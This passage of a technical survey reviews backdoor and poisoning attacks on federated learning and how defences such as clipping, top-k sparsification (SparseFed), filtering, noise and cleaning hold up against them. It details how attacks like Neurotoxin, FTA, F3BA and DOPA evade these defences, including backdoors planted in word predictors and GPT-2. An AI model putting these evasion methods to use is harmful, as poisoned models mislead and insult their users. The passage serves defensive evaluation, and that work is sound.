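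One experiment gives some evidence that clipping works when attackers are a small share of the devices. On CIFAR-100, with 50,000 devices, 100 of them compromised, and 500 devices per round, clipping at a threshold of 5 stopped the basic attack. Each round had one attacker on average, or 0.2 per cent of the devices. The attackers were also weaker than in the main tests, so their low share may not be the only reason clipping worked.

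### Where clipping ranks in recent benchmarks

Three recent benchmarks test clipping independently. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model without attackers, then let attackers who controlled 10 per cent of the devices plant a backdoor. In most tests, the attack lasted 300 rounds, devices were selected at random, and the attackers trained on data containing a trigger but did not boost their updates. In a separate test, all the attackers took part in a single round and boosted their updates.

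| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, no defence | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boosted round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Pattern split between attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs (edge-case) | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
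| Generated pattern (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping stops model replacement almost perfectly but does very little against most patient attackers, whose updates are not unusually long. Without attackers, it lowered test accuracy from 74.8 to 73.3 per cent, the smallest drop among the robust rules.

No aggregation rule could have fully stopped IBA, because its generated patterns exploit weaknesses that even an honestly trained model has. The patterns caused the CIFAR-10 model to misclassify images up to 60 per cent of the time before the attackers had sent any malicious updates. A poor score against IBA is therefore only partly due to the defence.

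Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, with every device taking part in every round. Against attacks meant to ruin a model of handwritten digits, clipping raised average accuracy from 62.4 to 77.9 per cent, the third-best result. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 57.2 to 65.4 per cent and came seventh. Against data poisoning and backdoors on the digits, it came 15th, with an average attack accuracy of 75.6 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for plain averaging. These results fit both sides of the dispute, because they show that a norm limit is a respectable defence against attempts to ruin the model but a poor one against backdoors.

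FLTrust had the best average against backdoors, 18.8 per cent. It compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data. FLAME came second with 22.2 per cent, followed by Bulyan with 27.8 per cent and Krum with 29.1 per cent. An operator without representative clean data cannot use FLTrust, and all four rules require either access to individual updates or resource-intensive cryptography to compare them.

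Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied backdoors whose trigger several attackers share in *SoK*, another survey with experiments. They used 100 devices, four of them malicious, and picked ten at random each round. On CIFAR-10, when every attacker used the whole trigger, clipping with a little noise left attack accuracy at 71.5 per cent. Attack accuracy was 27.7 per cent with FLAME, 20.6 per cent with FLTrust and 9.4 per cent with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of keeping one.

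The Krum family succeeded here but failed in the SparseFed tests. In Lian and colleagues' set-up, each device had hundreds of images from several classes, so honest updates resembled one another much more. Multi-Krum also did well in BackFed, where Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know. Even with that information, it failed against IBA. An operator whose devices hold plenty of varied data should therefore consider Multi-Krum or FLAME. The SparseFed tests are more relevant to phones that each hold only a few examples with little variety.

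None of the three benchmarks tested top-k sparsification, so their rankings don't include SparseFed. Its results can't simply be added to the rankings, because the test conditions differed. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, attackers made up a tenth of the participants in an average round, five times their share in the main SparseFed tests. Lian and colleagues found that going from one attacker to several raised attack accuracy in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 points on average, so a fivefold difference could easily reverse a ranking.

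### How to run a fair test

To find out whether SparseFed would protect a particular model, an operator has to test it on that model. The following procedure combines the three benchmarks' practices with checks for weaknesses specific to SparseFed.

1. **Copy the real deployment.** Use the expected number of devices per round and a realistic split of the data. Record how many attackers actually take part in each round, since the share of compromised devices gives only the average. Test a few higher shares as well.

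2. **Vary $L$ and $k$ together.** A strict threshold can make a useless $k$ look effective, and a small $k$ can hide a threshold that is too loose. Panda and colleagues considered four thresholds and seven values of $k$, which make 28 combinations. Add clipping alone at each threshold, with ordinary momentum, because SparseFed at $k = d$ loses its momentum and is not a fair substitute. Retune the learning rate for each serious candidate.

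3. **Measure both accuracies with and without the attack.** The unattacked model's attack accuracy shows how often the attackers would get their way by accident. Leave the attackers' chosen images out of the ordinary test set. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they made up 5 per cent of it, so a fully successful attack lowered test accuracy by up to 5 points through those images alone.

4. **Let the attackers know the defence and tune their attack to it.** They should know $L$, $k$ and the use of momentum and error memory. One attacker should aim at the parameters the server is about to change, and another should push slowly on parameters that honest devices rarely use. Tuning can decide the result. On FEMNIST, attackers who trained on all 3,000 sevens at once did a hundred times worse, by Panda and colleagues' measure, than attackers who used batches of 300.

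5. **Keep training after the attack stops.** Dao and colleagues continued for 300 rounds and counted how long attack accuracy stayed above 50 per cent. SparseFed may need longer, because its memory can still hold the attackers' entries when they leave, and attack accuracy could rise after their last update. At $k = 5{,}000$, 300 rounds allow at most 1.5 million changes, enough for less than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 model's parameters. In a simulation, the tester can keep a second memory for the attackers' contributions alone, clear it at the same positions as the real one, and watch how much remains.

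6. **Repeat every run and report each result.** Some backdoors either take hold or fail completely, so an average of 50 per cent may describe no run that actually happened. Lian and colleagues used five random seeds per configuration and reported how many agreed.

The experiment code also needs checking. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL let attackers use pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their defended CIFAR-10 runs because their first version applied the defences to batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages that some networks store alongside their parameters. A SparseFed test on such a network could have the same problem, because top-k would treat these averages as ordinary parameters and leave most of them out of date.

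## What the defence does not stop

SparseFed limits how attackers can change the model, but an attack can still succeed if any of several conditions outside the algorithm's control fails. Honest devices must have data that contradicts the backdoor, the backdoor must require changes to parameters that honest devices are not already changing, and there must be few attackers. The server and the starting model must also be trustworthy.

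### Backdoors that honest data does not contradict

Clipping and top-k slow a backdoor down, but honest devices have to undo the malicious changes that remain. They can do this only if they hold correctly labelled examples of the attackers' inputs. The edge-case attack, which Hongyi Wang and colleagues published in 2020, uses rare inputs that honest devices are unlikely to hold. In one version, the attackers label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

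Suppose two attackers in a round of 100 devices each push a parameter by 0.5 after clipping, for a total of 1. If all 98 honest devices hold examples that contradict the attack and each pushes back by 0.02, their total is 1.96 and the parameter moves the other way. If only one honest device holds such an example, 98 per cent of the attackers' push remains.

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured how long backdoors survive after the attackers leave, with the server clipping updates in every test. They define lifespan as the number of rounds until attack accuracy falls below 50 per cent. A backdoor that made the model confuse two ordinary classes of photograph lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, despite a shorter attack on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so honest devices had less data to correct the error with. With the airline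 photographs, the CIFAR-100 backdoor faded too slowly for the researchers to measure its lifespan.

Top-k could make rare backdoors harder to remove, because corrections from a handful of devices are small and must build up in the error memory before they reach the model. In the one relevant SparseFed experiment, however, the backdoor about Athens faded faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone. Panda and colleagues' image tests are weak evidence about rare backdoors because they used ordinary photographs, so honest devices had data that contradicted the backdoor.

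Because the attackers' inputs are rare, few people will come across them by chance, which also limits the damage. These backdoors are more dangerous when the attacker can supply the input, for example by submitting a photograph to a content filter.

### Backdoors on parameters that honest devices seldom change

The Neurotoxin attack keeps backdoors out of the parameters that honest devices change most, so later honest training is less likely to overwrite the backdoors. Ashwinee Panda, one of its two lead authors, is also the first author of SparseFed.

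The main tests used a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 simulated devices, ten of them in each round. One attacker took part in each of 80 rounds and taught the model to complete a phrase about people of a certain skin colour with an insult. The table gives the lifespans in rounds.

| Length of the trigger phrase | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 | 123 |
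| Two words | 54 | 93 |
| One word | 32 | 122 |

Honest users often type common words, so their training soon erases an ordinary one-word backdoor. Neurotoxin made such a backdoor last almost four times as long. In rounds of 100 devices with a single attacker, it also extended the lifespan of a three-word backdoor from 56 rounds to 154. The attacker sent about one in 2,000 of the updates in that run.

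The server in all these runs used clipping, not SparseFed. Zhang and colleagues tested SparseFed separately on the Reddit model and found that it reduced the attack, "but not entirely". They show the result only as a graph and do not report k or the clipping threshold.

This result is odd, because SparseFed applies only the largest entries and Neurotoxin avoids the parameters where those entries usually are. Zhang and colleagues point out the conflict but do not explain why the attack still worked. The error memory may explain it, because a small push can build up there until the server applies it, as in the six-parameter example. An attacker who repeats the same push for 40 rounds needs entries only a fortieth as large as the smallest one the server selects, or even smaller with momentum. Honest devices seldom change these parameters, so little cancels the push as it builds up.

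Neurotoxin's choice of parameters may also help it. The attacker avoids the parameters that changed most in the previous round, which under SparseFed are the ones whose stored entries the server has just cleared. The attacker therefore targets parameters for which the error memory still holds accumulated updates. Both explanations are inferences from how the algorithm works. Repeating the test without the error memory would show whether the memory is responsible, although removing it would also harm honest training.

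A working backdoor evidently needs some of the parameters that honest devices also use. For one set of trigger phrases, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 44 rounds to 197 when the attacker avoided the busiest 5 per cent of parameters, but fell to six when the attacker avoided the busiest 45 per cent. This counts against the premise that attackers and honest devices need different parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters. Its test accuracy was already 28.7 per cent when the attack began in the first round, so the devices were fine-tuning a trained model, as the nuclear-security laboratories may do with theirs. Backdoors were easier to insert in GPT-2 than in the smaller word predictor and kept a higher attack accuracy after the attacker left. Neurotoxin added little because ordinary backdoors already lasted.

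The researchers conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. But the attack on the smaller model began in round 2,000, so the difference in timing may explain part of the result. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards.

### Triggers that need little change to the model

In most of their image tests, Panda and colleagues had attackers try to make the model misclassify unaltered photographs, which requires a distinctive change to the model. The task is easier for an attacker who can also alter the photographs, because a well-chosen alteration helps cause the error and the model needs to change less.

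*FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small neural network to add a faint pattern to each image, varying the pattern from image to image. The pattern makes the classifier process the altered image much as it processes unaltered images of the target class, so the classifier needs little retraining to misclassify it. The poisoned update therefore looks like one from an honest device and is more likely to change the same parameters, so top-k does not filter it out.

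In a test against SparseFed on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, one of the ten devices in each round was compromised. FTA reached 90 per cent attack accuracy by round 150, while Neurotoxin fluctuated between 22 and 36 per cent. Two simpler attacks with fixed patterns failed.

The result is compatible with Panda and colleagues' finding that attackers gained almost nothing from knowing the top k in advance. Those attackers left the images unaltered, so they had to force the backdoor onto the parameters that honest devices had chosen. FTA changes the images until those parameters are enough for the backdoor to work.

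An FTA backdoor is somewhat less durable than Neurotoxin's. On Fashion-MNIST without a defence, the attackers had left long before round 500 of training, when attack accuracy was 73 per cent for FTA, 82 per cent for Neurotoxin and 12 per cent for an ordinary backdoor.

Similar attacks can last longer. The attack in *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also makes the model's internal representation of a triggered image similar to that of the target class. *SPA* reports that a backdoor from a single device still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, whereas conventional backdoors typically fade after 100 to 200.

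#### A second test of SparseFed

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested SparseFed against an attack called F3BA. The attack alters roughly 1 per cent of the model's parameters, those that matter least for ordinary accuracy, and adapts a small square in the image to them. The attacker controlled four of the 20 devices. The table compares their results with FTA's.

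| | F3BA, CIFAR-10 | F3BA, Tiny-ImageNet | FTA, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 10,000 | 400,000 | Not reported |
| Clipping threshold | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rounds | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Attack accuracy | 99.8% | 82.8% | 90% |
| Test accuracy | 57.7% | 11.1% | Not reported |

The F3BA figures are weak evidence against a well-tuned SparseFed. Fang and Chen chose k "based on the model architecture and task complexity" and reported no tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet they used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, so their k was about 3.6 per cent of the model. That is almost five times the largest share that Panda and colleagues used in their accuracy tests.

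The Tiny-ImageNet model had also barely learned its task. With the same number of attackers and rounds, Bulyan reached 25.7 per cent test accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. Bulyan normally lowers accuracy a lot, so SparseFed's even lower scores suggest poor settings, too little training or both.

Fang and Chen suspect that top-k failed against their attack, F3BA, because its updates are not necessarily small. A loose clipping threshold would explain this. So would F3BA's focus on few parameters, because it can then change each one by more without exceeding a fixed total length. Testing F3BA at several clipping thresholds would show which explanation matters more.

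The FTA test is more convincing because, although Qiao and colleagues also leave out the settings, their SparseFed stopped the two simpler attacks. But it faced far more attackers than it did in Panda and colleagues' main tests, where 2 per cent of devices were compromised.

### One compromised device under strict clipping

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker only one device in 100. The server picked ten devices per round, so the attacker took part about five times during the 50 rounds of the attack. *DOPA* optimised the trigger on several simulated copies of the model, each trained slightly differently, so that it would keep working as honest devices changed the real model.

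The tests below used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and each device held a fairly even mix of data. The percentages are attack accuracies measured shortly after the attack ended. A3FL optimises its trigger, as DOPA does.

| Attack | Compromised devices | Clipping at 1.0 | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 23.7% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 79.4% |
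| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 90.6% |

The result at the stricter threshold is remarkable because the attacker could hardly move the model. If all ten devices in a round have equal weight, an update of length 0.1 moves the average by at most 0.01. Five such updates add up to at most 0.05, half of what two attackers among 100 devices can do in one round at a threshold of 5.

A change that small probably cannot teach a network with 11 million parameters a new behaviour from scratch. The trigger may already come close to fooling an honestly trained model, as the IBA patterns did in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. Measuring how often the finished trigger fools an unattacked model would test this. To the extent that the trigger works without poisoning, no method of combining updates can stop it.

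Clipping still helps against some optimised triggers. The stricter threshold cut the success rate of A3FL from a single device from 99.2 to 23.7 per cent. A3FL's success also depends on how the honest data is distributed. When each device held mostly a few classes, A3FL reached only 13.3 per cent at the looser threshold, while DOPA still reached 100 per cent. Qin and colleagues did not test SparseFed.

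These attacks work only if someone adds the trigger to an input when the model is in use. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are unlikely to appear naturally. An attacker can add a trigger to a photograph before uploading it, but cannot easily add one to the sentences that strangers type on their phones.

### Too many compromised devices

An attacker with enough devices does not need a clever trigger. The number of parameters on which attackers can match the honest entries in one round grows with the square of their share of the devices. In the earlier example with $L = 5$ and $k = 5{,}000$, two attackers among 100 devices could match them on 50 parameters, and ten could match them on 1,250. Twenty could match them on 5,000, enough to compete for every place in the top k, so top-k would offer no protection. This calculation ignores the error memory, which helps attackers further.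 F3BA's attackers also controlled a fifth of the devices.

Defences that filter updates also weaken as more devices are compromised. Fang and Chen tested the F3BA attack against the Bulyan defence on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices. After 100 rounds, attack accuracy was 10.4 per cent with two compromised devices, 61.2 per cent with four and 88.9 per cent with eight.

Attackers also do not need a majority of all devices. If a keyboard model serves a small language community, someone who registers more fake phones than the community has real ones can outweigh the real phones' updates on words specific to that community, even though the fake phones may make up far less than 2 per cent of all devices.

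### Mislabelled data that looks plausible

A device can corrupt the model without sending an unusual update. If it follows the normal training procedure but uses wrong labels, its update may have a typical length and change the parameters that updates usually change. Neither clipping nor top-k can detect that the labels are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that installs software on its employees' phones to make a keyboard suggest an insult about a competitor. If the employees typed the insult often enough, their phones would send much the same updates without any tampering. A server that receives only updates cannot distinguish this campaign from people who sincerely hold that opinion.

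More elaborate detectors have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested one that compresses each update and checks how accurately it can be rebuilt, assuming that poisoned updates are harder to rebuild. The detector did not keep the backdoor out of a model trained on handwritten digits, because the attackers had trained on realistic data.

An operator can test the finished model on sentences or images where a mistake would be especially harmful, but this catches only the backdoors that someone thought to look for.

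### A dishonest server or a backdoored starting model

Clipping, error feedback and top-k all run on the server, so they cannot protect devices from the server. Whoever controls the server can skip the defence or write a backdoor directly into the model. *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes an honest server, and SparseFed needs the same assumption.

A group of hospitals could check the server by recomputing each round, because SparseFed always produces the same result from the same updates and stored vectors. But the hospitals would have to show one another their updates, and those updates can reveal information about their patients.

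SparseFed also does not stop a backdoor that is already in the starting model, because it limits only changes made during training. This risk applies to operators who fine-tune a downloaded model. The certified radius does not cover this case either, because it is based on comparing two runs that start with the same parameters, and both would start with the backdoor.

SparseFed may preserve a backdoor in the starting model longer than plain averaging would. When k is small, many parameters never change during training, so honest devices cannot overwrite what those parameters already contain. An operator should therefore test or clean the starting model before the first round.

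### Adding noise

Noise helps against Neurotoxin in particular. In Zhang and colleagues' Reddit tests, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut the lifespan of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 rounds to 41 and that of an ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13. Noise disturbs all parameters equally, including those that honest updates barely change, which is where Neurotoxin places its backdoor. It has less effect on an ordinary backdoor because honest updates already disturb the parameters that backdoor uses.

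DOPA reached 100 per cent attack accuracy when the server combined clipping with noise. Fang and Chen found that F3BA also succeeded nearly every time against CRFL with a noise level of 0.001. Adding enough noise to stop F3BA in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

### Training honest devices against triggers

FedBAP adds protection on the devices rather than on the server. Honest devices look for a patch that resembles a likely trigger, then train the model not to depend on it. The method doesn't have to identify the attackers, and compromised devices cannot stop honest ones from training this way.

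Yan and colleagues report that FedBAP lowered attack success by 97.2 to 97.6 per cent under one type of attack, but by at most 6.3 per cent under two others. It may be a useful addition against backdoors triggered by a patch, but backdoors triggered by rare photographs or ordinary sentences have no patch to find. Searching for a patch also takes extra computation, since each device has to try every class as the attacker's possible target.

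### Filtering updates and cleaning the model

Filtering removes suspicious updates before averaging, so it works best against attackers whose updates stand out. FTA's updates do not stand out much, and the attack got past FLAME's filter on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with more than 99 per cent attack accuracy. DOPA reached 99.1 per cent against FLAME, but only 46.0 per cent against FLTrust and 42.8 per cent against Krum.

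Fenaux and colleagues argue that filtering should be followed by cleaning, which removes what the filter missed. They classify backdoors by the distance between the average honest update $\bar u_H$ and the average poisoned update $\bar u_A$:

$$\delta = \lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar u_H] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_A] \rVert .$$

Filters and limits on influence stop backdoors with $\delta$ above some threshold $\delta_1$. Cleaning removes backdoors with $\delta$ below some threshold $\delta_2$, because they have changed the model only slightly. An attacker can still succeed with a $\delta$ between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, unless the two defences overlap ($\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$).

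Cleaning a model means fine-tuning it on 2,000 trustworthy images, about 4 per cent of the training data and less than an average device held. The learning rate starts high, and a limit on the gradients keeps it from ruining the model. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices, against attackers who saw every honest update and knew how the server combined them.

| Defence | Compromised devices | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
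|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning alone | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Clipping and cleaning | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| FLAME and cleaning | 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum and cleaning | 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics and cleaning | 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Multi-Metrics is a filter that compares updates using several measures of distance. Combining a filter with cleaning worked far better than either alone, and the results were similar with non-IID data. But Fenaux and colleagues call a defence unbroken if attack accuracy stays below 50 per cent. By that standard, a defence can count as unbroken even if a backdoor works on more than a third of the attacker's inputs, which could still do a lot of harm.

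Their theory also describes a backdoor by a single distance, but its location in the model matters too. When Zhang and colleagues clipped updates, choosing different parameters for a backdoor extended its lifespan from 32 rounds to 122. An attacker might therefore build a backdoor that survives cleaning without moving further from the honest updates. Ordinary Neurotoxin failed to do this, reaching at most 4 per cent attack accuracy against the three combinations of filter and cleaning, but it was not designed to survive fine-tuning.

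The researchers did not test SparseFed with cleaning. The closest of these combinations is clipping with cleaning, where cleaning raised the number of compromised devices needed to defeat clipping from one to four. Cleaning also works with secure aggregation because, unlike the filters, it doesn't need access to individual updates.

An operator who cleans a SparseFed model should empty the error memory and the momentum before resuming training. Both may still contain the attackers' entries, which the server could otherwise apply to the cleaned model.
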